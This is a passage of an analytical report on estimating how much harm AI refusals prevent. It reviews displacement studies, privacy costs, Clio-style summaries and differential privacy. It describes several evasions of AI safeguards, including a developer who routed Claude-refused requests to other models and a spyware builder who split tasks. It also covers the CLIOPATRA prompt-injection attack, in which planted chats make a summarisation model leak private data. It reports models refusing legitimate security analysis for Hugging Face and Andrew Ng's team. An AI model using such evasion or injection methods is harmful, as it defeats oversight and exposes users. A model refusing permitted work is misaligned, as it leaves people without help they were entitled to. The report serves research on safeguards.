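In 2013, Google and Microsoft removed child sexual abuse material from their search results, filtered searches for it and added warnings. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, tracked 72 English search terms that people mostly used to look for this material. On Google, searches for these terms fell by 67% in about a year. Searches for adult pornography stayed steady, so a general decline in pornography searches could not explain the fall. Searches for abuse material also stayed steady on Yandex, a Russian search engine without similar blocks. If many people had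 switched search engines, searches on Yandex should have risen.

This is good evidence against one kind of displacement, but Steel could not tell whether people had given up or moved to file-sharing networks or anonymous sites. Some may also have changed their vocabulary, since about a fifth of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014. The useful part for AI is the comparison with a service that didn't change its safeguards. But the data only count searches, so, like a log of AI requests, they don't show how many people stopped doing harm.

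Randomised trials provide stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) used a decoy website that seemed to offer "barely legal" pornography, as a legal substitute for abuse material. They randomly assigned 474 men aged 18 to 30 who tried to reach the site. One group went straight to the entrance page, where three quarters tried to enter. The others first saw a warning about the law or an offer of help, and 35% to 47% tried to enter.

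Two earlier trials by the same research team had similar results, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of evaluated programmes. In one, 73% of 100 men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 48% of 99 men who saw a warning about arrest, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% interval roughly 12 to 38). In the other, the decoy offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of 102 men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of 177 men who saw a text warning.

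Because the men were assigned at random, the warnings very probably caused these differences. But the men without a warning saw no extra screen, so the trials can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of an interruption. The biggest weakness for estimating harm is that each trial recorded only whether a man tried to enter one website, when he could have visited a different one a minute later.

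Unlike a refusal, a warning also leaves the choice to the user, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people persist after a refusal. The design could still be very useful to an AI provider. The provider could randomly vary the wording of refusals, with one version simply declining and another mentioning the law or offering support, and compare how many people try again. Nobody would get harmful help, so this avoids the main ethical problem with randomly answering requests. However, it would measure only the effect of the wording, not the effect of refusing.

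### What happens after a blocked search

Searches for abuse material on the pornography site Pornhub in the UK trigger a warning and, for part of the period studied, also triggered a chatbot that directed people to support. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that 82% of the 2.8 million users who triggered the warning did not search for such material again during the session.

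According to *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), the data consist mainly of sessions, and one person can have several, so the 82% is not the share of people who gave up. A session lasts as long as the browser keeps a tracking cookie, which can be months, but someone who deletes the cookie starts a new session. Searches for abuse material on the site fell over the course of the project, but the evaluators had no data from before the warning began to compare with.

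Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, is a closer parallel to an AI refusal. When someone makes a banned search, Ahmia shows a link to an anonymous self-help programme instead of results. Over 140 days in 2025, more than 3 million of its almost 20 million searches triggered this response. For the last 70 days, Ó Ciardha and colleagues rotated nine messages from day to day, except on every tenth day, when they chose them at random. Every message that gave a reason to seek help got more clicks than a neutral one, and messages about harm to children got the most.

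The share of blocked searches that led to a click for help rose from 8.73% before the new messages to 15.67% afterwards. The new page also put the link to the programme first, which may explain some of the increase. A click for help is a better sign that someone wants to stop than silence is. But about 84% of blocked searches did not lead to a click, and the study can't show what people did after those searches.

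*Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) found that 25 of the 100 most common searches on Ahmia in January 2023 were for abuse material, even though the site was already blocking such searches. These searches could have come from the same people trying again or from newcomers who didn't know about the blocks.

Ahmia's warning page also linked to an anonymous questionnaire, and an AI provider could do the same. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by the Finnish charity Protect Children, describes a survey of more than 6,000 people who were looking for abuse material. Of those who had seen a warning before, 17% said they had clicked for help, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure is hard to use because it combines people who stopped with people who only thought about it. The survey is also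 likely to miss people who gave up after their first warning, since they would not have come back to answer it.

### Where refused AI users go

There is no comparable study of AI users, only individual cases. After ChatGPT refused to help a user with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user apparently went ahead without it. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes several more cases, in which displacement took different forms.

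One bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. The researcher began with Claude Sonnet 4 and moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired the older model. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly provided clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

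If Anthropic is right, the safeguards reduced the help this person got without stopping the work. Recording the case as either a success or a failure would lose that information. The relevant effect is the difference between what the strong and weak models contributed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher tried a stronger model first, so the researcher could have switched to the weaker model after a refusal or chosen it to avoid one.

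Another case involves a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic then found that the platform's developer had built a system to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then started sending biology requests straight to more permissive models, and built a test to check that no request Claude would reject reached Claude.

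After the developer made this change, fewer of the platform's dangerous requests would have reached Claude. Refusals would have fallen, and anyone relying on one provider's logs could have wrongly concluded that people had given up. Because the switch was automatic, individual scientists may never have noticed a refusal. Anthropic lists such switching between models among the methods that researchers linked to certain states routinely use to get around its controls.

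People can also change their approach without leaving. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. Providers can find this kind of displacement most easily because the later requests are in their own logs.

### When legitimate users leave

The clearest public example of someone switching models after a refusal involves the victim of an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that leading US models declined to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI later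 gave the company access through a programme for trusted users.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team wanted to check its own software for security flaws, but Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

These two cases show that skilled users can switch quickly, but we can't estimate a displacement rate from them, because Hugging Face and Ng both argue publicly for open models and had good reason to publicise what happened, while a criminal who switches has good reason to keep quiet. A silent account can also be misleading. A provider that counted Hugging Face as an attacker who gave up would have been wrong about both the intention and the outcome.

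The harm done by misusers who go elsewhere after a refusal depends on what they find there. When Mai tested models on fraud and cybercrime, the most useful answers came from two open-weight models that had been altered to remove their safeguards. Someone who leaves a well-protected model and finds one of these could get more help than someone who stays and keeps rewording the request.

### What criminals say about refusals

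Criminals' conversations suggest that good alternatives are harder to find than Mai's tests imply. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely and later added material up to July 2026.

In the early years, forum users often found ways around the safeguards of mainstream models. From late 2024 they grew more frustrated, because new methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to older methods that still worked on open models running on their own machines, but these models were generally much less useful, ran more slowly and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. In 2026, users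 were still looking for ways around refusals, and the methods had become more elaborate.

The two studies are compatible because Mai measured only how useful a model's answers were in a test. A criminal also has to find the model, run it and turn its answers into something that works.

But making AI harder to use doesn't necessarily prevent much crime. Hughes and colleagues also found that unskilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. If a beginner who is refused help downloads a script and carries out the same attack, the refusal hasn't prevented it.

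Forum posts also come from a skewed group. Someone who gives up crime after a refusal has little reason to stay and write about it, and someone with a method that works may keep it secret. Professional gangs may not discuss their work on these forums. How researchers choose threads can add another bias. When Hughes and colleagues used an AI model to pick out relevant threads, the selection gave a misleading picture of what people were doing compared with random samples. An analyst who searches only for complaints about refusals would overestimate how much refusals matter to criminals.

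Prices might be more informative than opinions. In 2023, one forum user was selling AI-generated fake nude images of real women for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of such services over time could indicate how well safeguards work. If the images become harder to make, the price should rise, although demand and competition would also affect it.

### Calculating the net effect

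The formula for prevented harm can now include displacement. In an invented example, a model refuses 1,000 would-be misusers, and none of them later gets the help from it. If it had helped them, 200 would have done harm. Half of the 1,000 go elsewhere, and 75 of those 500 (15%) do harm. If the other 500 do no harm, refusals prevent 200 − 75 = 125 harms.

In general:

prevented harm = n × (h₁ − d × g)

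Here d is the share of refused people who go elsewhere, and g is the share of those who then do harm. Their product is the h₀ of the earlier formula, and n and h₁ mean the same as before. The result depends heavily on both d and g:

| Share who go elsewhere (d) | 5% of them do harm | 15% do harm | 25% do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 170 | 150 |
| 50% | 175 | 125 | 75 |
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 0 |

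An analyst who knows only how many people go elsewhere therefore knows very little. If 80% do, refusals could prevent 160 harms or none.

The most determined people are probably the most likely to keep looking, so the 500 who go elsewhere are probably not typical of the 1,000. Suppose they include 160 of the 200 who would have done harm with the original model's help. If the alternatives were as good as that model, all 160 would still do harm, and refusals would prevent only 40 harms. The original figure of 75 would then mean that worse tools, or the extra effort, stopped more than half of these determined people. If the 500 were typical, they would include only 100 of the 200, and the same figure of 75 would mean that the alternatives are nearly as good as the original model.

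The calculation also treats all harms as equal. If displaced people use weaker tools and each does half as much damage, the 75 harms count as 37.5, and refusals prevent the equivalent of 162.5 harms instead of 125. Diffusion, where people also give up on other models, would increase the total further, so an analyst who subtracts displacement but never looks for diffusion will tend to underestimate the benefit.

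To estimate d × g directly, researchers could follow a random sample of refused people, as in the handgun study. If they followed 200 people and found that 15 did harm by any route, the estimate would be 7.5%, the same as in the example, with a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 12%. Even if researchers knew exactly that 200 harms would occur without refusals, the estimated number prevented would still range from roughly 80 to 154.

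### Counting people who never ask

People who never ask are the hardest to count because they leave no request to sample and no account to follow. Researchers who could find them would still have to separate those who expected a refusal from those who feared the police, lost interest or didn't think AI would help.

A survey of the general public is unlikely to work. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has dropped a harmful plan because they expected an AI model to refuse. A survey of 20,000 adults would reach about two of them. If 0.5% of the others said they had done the same, by mistake or as a joke, there would be about 100 false cases.

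Some of the real cases would also lie. Researchers can encourage honesty by asking each person to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't incriminate anyone, and the analyst can subtract the half of respondents expected to have got heads. But the coin tosses add so much random variation that the margin of error with 20,000 people would be about 1.4 percentage points, or 140 times the share the survey is meant to measure.

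Forum records can show that this kind of deterrence exists, for example if an experienced user tells others not to bother with a certain model because it refuses everything. They can't show how many readers took the advice, or whether those readers gave up or chose another model.

Researchers could get more detail by interviewing convicted fraudsters about whether they considered using AI, which models they avoided and what they did after a refusal. The answers would help to explain displacement, but the share of fraudsters who were refused is easily mistaken for the share of refused people who commit fraud. Suppose there were 375 fraudsters in total and 20% of them, or 75, had been refused. If the provider had refused 1,000 people, 7.5% of those refused would have committed fraud.

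Interviews with convicted offenders also leave out everyone who gave up before committing a crime. The interviewer would meet only the people whom refusals had failed to stop, just as Wald had data only on the planes that came back.

An indirect estimate may be the best available. In Steel's data, searches for abuse material began to fall in July 2013, when Britain's prime minister publicly called on Google and Microsoft to act. The companies did not announce their new warnings until November, so publicity may have deterred some people before they saw a warning. The timing is not conclusive, however, because Steel also says the companies introduced their controls in the middle of the year.

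An AI provider could look for a similar fall after it announces stricter safeguards. In an invented example, harmful attempts on its model fall from 1,000 a month to 700, while attempts on a rival model with unchanged safeguards rise from 1,000 to 1,100. If nothing else changed, up to 100 of the 300 missing attempts may have moved to the rival. The people behind the other 200 or more could have given up or moved to an open model, where nobody can count their attempts. The comparison would also miss anyone who stopped asking before the announcement.

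## Weighing the privacy costs of collecting the data

To better estimate how well refusals work, a provider has to read refused requests, link accounts and find out what people did next. Most of the people this exposes have done nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, a classifier blocked 50,895 requests in one day, and only 900 of them were malicious. An analyst should therefore start with the data that expose people least, and ask for more only if the extra data could change a decision.

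| Data | What it adds to the estimate | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Daily totals of requests and blocks | Trends, and the effect of a new classifier on the number of blocks | Almost nobody, unless a count is very small |
| A reviewed random sample of blocks | The malicious share of blocks | The users in the sample, nearly all of them legitimate |
| Linked accounts | The attempt block rate, including retries | Everyone who shares an account, device or network with a refused person |
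| Lists matched across providers | Some of the displacement, and an estimate of people on neither list | Users of both services, including anyone whom one company flagged by mistake |
| Follow-up of named people | The share who do harm after a refusal, by any route | Each person followed, perhaps to the police as well |

If staff reviewed 2,000 of that day's blocked requests, they would read about 1,965 legitimate ones. Linking accounts reveals much more about each person, because the analyst also needs the requests that the model answered.

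Following people up is the most intrusive step, and it makes earlier mistakes more serious. Suppose researchers want to follow 200 misusers, and every blocked request comes from a different person. Reviewers would have to read about 11,300 blocked requests to find them. If the reviewers wrongly judged 1% of the legitimate requests to be malicious, they would add 111 innocent people, more than a third of everyone under investigation. These errors would also lower the estimated share of misusers who do harm. If 15 of the 200 misusers did harm and none of the innocent people did, the estimate would be 4.8% instead of 7.5%.

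### When a court wants the logs

Once a provider has stored a conversation, other people can demand it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduces their work. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all its ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. District judge Sidney Stein replied that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. That September, OpenAI stopped being required to keep new chats.

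Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million logs with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work instead, but Wang rejected the offer and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, Wang considered the users' privacy but found it sufficiently protected because the 20 million logs were a small sample of tens of billions, OpenAI had de-identified them, and a court order limited what the publishers could do with them.

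Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text. Logs from after the filter would presumably contain less of the copying that the publishers wanted to measure.

OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, since the logs could help its opponents, but its offer to search for relevant chats would have exposed fewer people. However, OpenAI would have determined which chats became evidence by choosing the search terms. Researchers studying refusals face the same choice between a targeted search, which exposes fewer legitimate users, and a random sample, which gives a less biased estimate. Removing names doesn't make a chat anonymous if the user has described their illness, job and home town.

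Governments also ask for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for chat content or other user data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier requests, covering 84 accounts. These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but governments are more likely to request data about someone on a list of suspected misusers than about most other users.

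### When a provider tells the police

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for conversations involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rules then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account.

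The June 2025 ban would have appeared as a success in a table of enforcement figures, but the user returned, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed her. The case therefore supports linking accounts and following people up, and also greater caution about what a provider does with the results.

OpenAI has since loosened its rules for referring users. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned. The standard is still an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and trained staff review each flagged account in context.

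A looser rule catches more dangerous people and many more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider reviews 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone:

| | Accounts referred | Future attackers | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Looser rule | 2,000 | 15 | 1,985 |

The looser rule refers ten more attackers, along with 189 other people for each one. Preventing ten attacks could easily justify that, but the police may visit teenagers, novelists or people in a mental health crisis. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, the company made a similar point about the distress an unannounced visit could cause a young person.

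Referrals also complicate the estimate. If the police visit someone after a refusal and that person does no harm, the visit may be the reason rather than the refusal. An analyst has to record referrals and either analyse the people referred separately or describe the result as the combined effect of refusal and referral.

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over the attack. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. It is also trying to keep thousands of her messages sealed. The attorney general quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge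 shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) says the company had already refused to share her chat history with the provincial government. When British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, it asked a court to review the order (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

While the messages stay sealed, the public can't check how often ChatGPT refused her requests or what it said when it didn't refuse. Privacy can protect users, but it can also shield a company's conduct from scrutiny. This is a reason to let independent reviewers see sensitive records that the public can't.

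### How being watched changes what people ask

People who know that someone may read their requests will ask for different things, and many of those who change their requests had legitimate reasons for the original ones. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

The best-known measurement comes from Jonathon Penney's 2016 study *Chilling Effects*. It compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Views fell by almost 30%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Wikipedia traffic as a whole didn't follow the same pattern.

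This is a before-and-after comparison, so news events could explain some of the change, and page counts can't show whether readers went to another site. But reading an encyclopedia is legal, and very few of the readers who left could have been terrorists. Someone typing a private question into a chatbot has at least as much reason to worry.

Measuring how well refusals work can change the result. Suppose the provider in the earlier example announces that staff will read a sample of blocked requests. In response, 30% of the legitimate users and 10% of the misusers stop sending the requests that would have been blocked. Daily blocks fall from 50,895 to about 35,800, and the malicious share rises from 1.8% to 2.3%. The provider also counts 10% fewer malicious blocks, and might credit its refusals with deterring misusers whom the announcement scared away. The remaining misusers may also word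 their requests more innocently, which would lower the count further.

A provider can limit this bias by keeping its monitoring the same throughout a comparison. Monitoring people secretly would avoid the bias, but it would deny them any say in how the provider uses their conversations.

### Summaries that nobody has to read the chats to make

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is a way to study conversations without having people read them. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced it, points out that human reviewers could not read millions of messages a day, and that some of the content would distress them.

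Clio first has a small Claude model answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or users. A larger model writes a short description of each remaining group, and another check scans for details that could identify someone. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts.

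*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that makes this kind of system leak private information. The attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the user's disease. If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker plants 49 chats that mention the known details and contain hidden instructions for the model that writes the group's description. If the user's chat falls into the same group, the group reaches 50, so Clio keeps it and the description reveals the disease.

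The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public chats and invented medical conversations as targets. One version of the attack guesses only when a description appears to reveal the disease. It recovered the disease from up to 65% of the target chats when Clio ran on Qwen models and from 17% when it ran on Claude models. Nearly every guess was right. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the recovery rate for Claude fell to 2%. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers tested such checks separately and found they missed major leaks.

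Anthropic commissioned an audit in 2026, before publishing the summaries from three studies that outside researchers designed. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the summaries and could not. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. But the audit only tested what an outsider could learn from published results, so it doesn't rule out an attack in which someone plants chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because each study uses a random sample and Anthropic doesn't reveal the dates in advance.

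Random sampling offers considerable protection. Suppose Anthropic samples 250,000 of the period's 100 million conversations, the same sample size it used for each study. Each conversation then has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. An attacker would need to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 of them into the sample, and the target's conversation would probably still not be in it.

A study of refusals would offer less of this protection because the pool is smaller. At the invented rate of 50,895 blocks a day, a month produces about 1.5 million, so a sample of 250,000 would include one in six of them. An attacker could also enter the pool deliberately by sending requests that the classifier is sure to block. Anthropic's argument is therefore weaker for the data that a refusal study needs most.

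The protections also make the results less accurate. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 250,000 conversations will contain about 25 malicious ones, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them all. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals.

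Anthropic also warns researchers that the descriptions sometimes overstate harm. The instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there isn't one. An analyst should always allow the answer "nothing notable", because otherwise most of the legitimate users who were refused could end up in categories that make them look dangerous.

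Two other limits make refusals harder to study. Anthropic removed or edited descriptions of how people got around its safeguards, which is sensible for security but hides some of the failures an analyst wants to count. Each study also drew a fresh sample, so it couldn't follow someone from a refusal to a later conversation. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes a separate version of Clio for safety work, whose results a small number of authorised staff can link back to individual accounts. That version could help count attempts, but it gives up much of the privacy that makes the research version attractive.

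### Adding noise to the counts

Annamalai and colleagues argue that protections like Clio's will remain unreliable without a formal guarantee. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. To provide it, a provider adds random noise to a count before publishing it, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person was in the data.

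Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. The method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The protection is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. At ε = 0.5, including someone's data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

For counts, the usual choice is noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The amount depends on how much one person could change the count:

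typical error = √2 × (most events one person can add) ÷ ε

If each person can add only one event and ε is 0.5, the typical error (standard deviation) is about 2.8. If one person can add 50 events, it is about 141.

| Most events per person | Typical error | Error on a count of 1,200 | Error on a count of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 50 | 141 | 12% | More than 23 times the count |

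Noise added to protect privacy hardly affects a count of 1,200 refused people but makes a count of 6 nearly useless. This is a problem for studying refusals because the most serious kinds of misuse are usually the rarest.

The second row shows why a provider should publish counts of people or attempts rather than requests. In a count of people, someone who rewords a request 50 times counts once. Counting at most five requests from each person would cut the typical error to 14, but would leave out the most persistent people's other requests. Either way, the provider has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise that person can change a count of people by two and gets weaker protection than promised.

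Publishing often also weakens privacy, because each new count reveals a little more about anyone who appears repeatedly. Under the simplest accounting, the total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for each count. To keep the total at 0.5 for a year, a provider that published a count every day could use an epsilon of only about 0.0014 for each, and the typical error would be about 1,030 people. If it published four quarterly counts instead, each would have a typical error of about 11. A provider that wants to show the effect of a new classifier should therefore choose a few dates in advance instead of publishing a daily series.

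For a follow-up study, the added noise may be acceptable. In the earlier example, researchers followed 200 people who had been refused, and 15 did harm. A statistics office could match the names with court records and return only the total, with noise at ε = 0.5. The noise would widen the margin of error by about a quarter. Researchers could estimate the share who did harm without learning who they were, although the provider would still have to send the names to the statistics office.

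### Matching lists without showing them

Two providers may want to know how many people they have both refused, either to study displacement or to estimate, using capture-recapture, how many people are on neither provider's list of refused users. If they exchanged these lists, each company would learn which of its customers the other suspected.

Private set intersection lets two companies count the email addresses or phone numbers that appear on both their lists without seeing each other's entries. Each company scrambles its entries with its own secret key and sends the result to the other, which scrambles it again with a second key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so an entry on both lists ends up as the same scrambled value. The companies can then shuffle the values and count the matches. Scrambling without secret keys would not be enough, because either company could scramble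 every possible phone number and look for matches.

This procedure finds only exact matches. A fraudster who uses a different email address for each service won't appear in the overlap, and these missed matches make capture-recapture overestimate the total. Human investigators might have connected the accounts by their writing style or the details of the fraud. The companies also have to stop each other from submitting a list with only one real name on it, since the overlap count would then reveal whether that person was on the other list.

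Adding noise to the overlap solves that problem but can make the estimate much less accurate. In an earlier invented example, lists of 400 and 150 people had 60 in common, which gave an estimated total of 1,000. A typical error of 2.8 in the overlap would change that estimate to about 955 or 1,050. Among careful fraudsters, lists of 160 and 60 had 6 people in common, which gave an estimated total of 1,600. The same error would change that estimate to about 1,100 or 3,000. Private matching therefore works best for common kinds of misuse and is least informative about careful people.

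Companies already share some information about individual cases. Anthropic says in its September 2026 misuse report that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Sharing intelligence can help stop a known group, but it doesn't produce a list suitable for estimation because the companies choose which cases to share.

### How long to keep conversations

Analysts can only study the data a provider keeps. Many business customers used to have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider analysed requests as they arrived and then discarded them. Even under these contracts, Anthropic kept its safety classifier results and could keep more when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Analysts can use classifier results to count blocks, but they can't check whether a block was a false refusal without the text.

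In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of retention if they wanted its most capable models. After objections, it announced an alternative that September called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to be introduced in phases during the autumn. OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. These are the main arrangements for business customers:

| Arrangement | What is kept | Who can read it |
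|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for its most capable models | Requests and answers for 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window of activity, which customers can store in their own cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Data on the customer's systems, or encrypted with the customer's keys | OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal |

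Anthropic's current list, *Covered Models*, includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The new rules didn't change consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already retained. OpenAI's new system doesn't change its consumer plans either.

Anthropic's case for retention is that some misuse can't be recognised from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of people who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get through. Other operations spread their work over several accounts or use a customer's stolen login, and detecting them requires comparing activity over time, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company said it expected the retention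 rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. Legitimate users could benefit, since the company planned to use the data to find and reduce false positives, according to a launch announcement quoted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

The argument is convincing, and it applies to measurement too, because nobody can count attempts without linking requests from the same person. But it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. If someone is refused, waits 40 days and then succeeds, the provider may have deleted the refusal, so the success will look like a first request. Keeping everything for a year would catch more of these cases, but it would also expose every legitimate user for about twelve times as long.

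The exceptions also affect the people in a refusal study. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations beyond 30 days and let reviewers read them, and if most flags are false, most of the people affected will be innocent. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected that the retention rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information, and that some raised concerns about European data-protection law.

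The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data, to collect no more than it needs and to delete the data when it is no longer necessary. Some of these rules are looser for research, provided there are safeguards. The rules for data about criminal offences are stricter, which could make it difficult to keep a list of suspected misusers. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but the standard for anonymity is strict. The test in draft guidance from European regulators is whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link them to other records or infer something specific about them. The United States has no general federal equivalent, although many states have privacy laws. OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that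 threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025).

Privacy advocates worry most about what monitoring will lead to. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, it would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and take emergency measures in a crisis. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to monitor more chats and report more of them to the police. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) had already opposed extending an earlier online-safety bill to chatbots. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy supports regulation but also warns against simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them. It would rather change how companies design their products.

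These objections apply more to compulsory monitoring and reporting than to keeping logs for 30 days to detect attacks. But keeping logs for one purpose makes it easier to use them for others, as happened with the ChatGPT logs in the copyright case. Having customers store the logs reduces that risk while keeping the request history that detection needs.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic therefore lacks important evidence for estimating how well refusals work, because it won't know how many flags were genuine unless customers tell it. Each quarter, customers could report only how many flags they reviewed and how many they confirmed, without revealing any conversation. This would fail if the customer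 was the misuser, like the developer who built a system to send another model the requests that Claude would refuse, so providers have to be careful about which customers they trust to review their own flags.

A provider could have reviewers code each attempt in the logs it does hold before the text expires, recording the type of harm, whether the system refused, whether the person tried again and whether they got the help. It could then delete the conversations and account details and keep only these codes. This would preserve most of the data needed to calculate an attempt block rate, but if the reviewers had misjudged an attempt, or the definition of "harmful" later changed, nobody could check the codes against the original conversations.

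## Combining the numbers into an estimate and checking it

Suppose a provider refused 5,000 people who asked for help with fraud last year, and wants to know how many frauds this prevented compared with running the same model without refusals. Its analyst multiplies three numbers, all invented here:

prevented harms = malicious people refused × share who would have done harm if helped × share of that harm prevented

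| Input | Low | Middle | High | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious people among the 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Review of a random sample from the logs |
| Share who would have done harm if helped | 5% | 10% | 20% | Comparison with similar people whom the model answered |
| Share of that harm prevented, after displacement | 30% | 50% | 70% | Follow-up of refused people |
| Prevented harms | 8 | 50 | 210 | |

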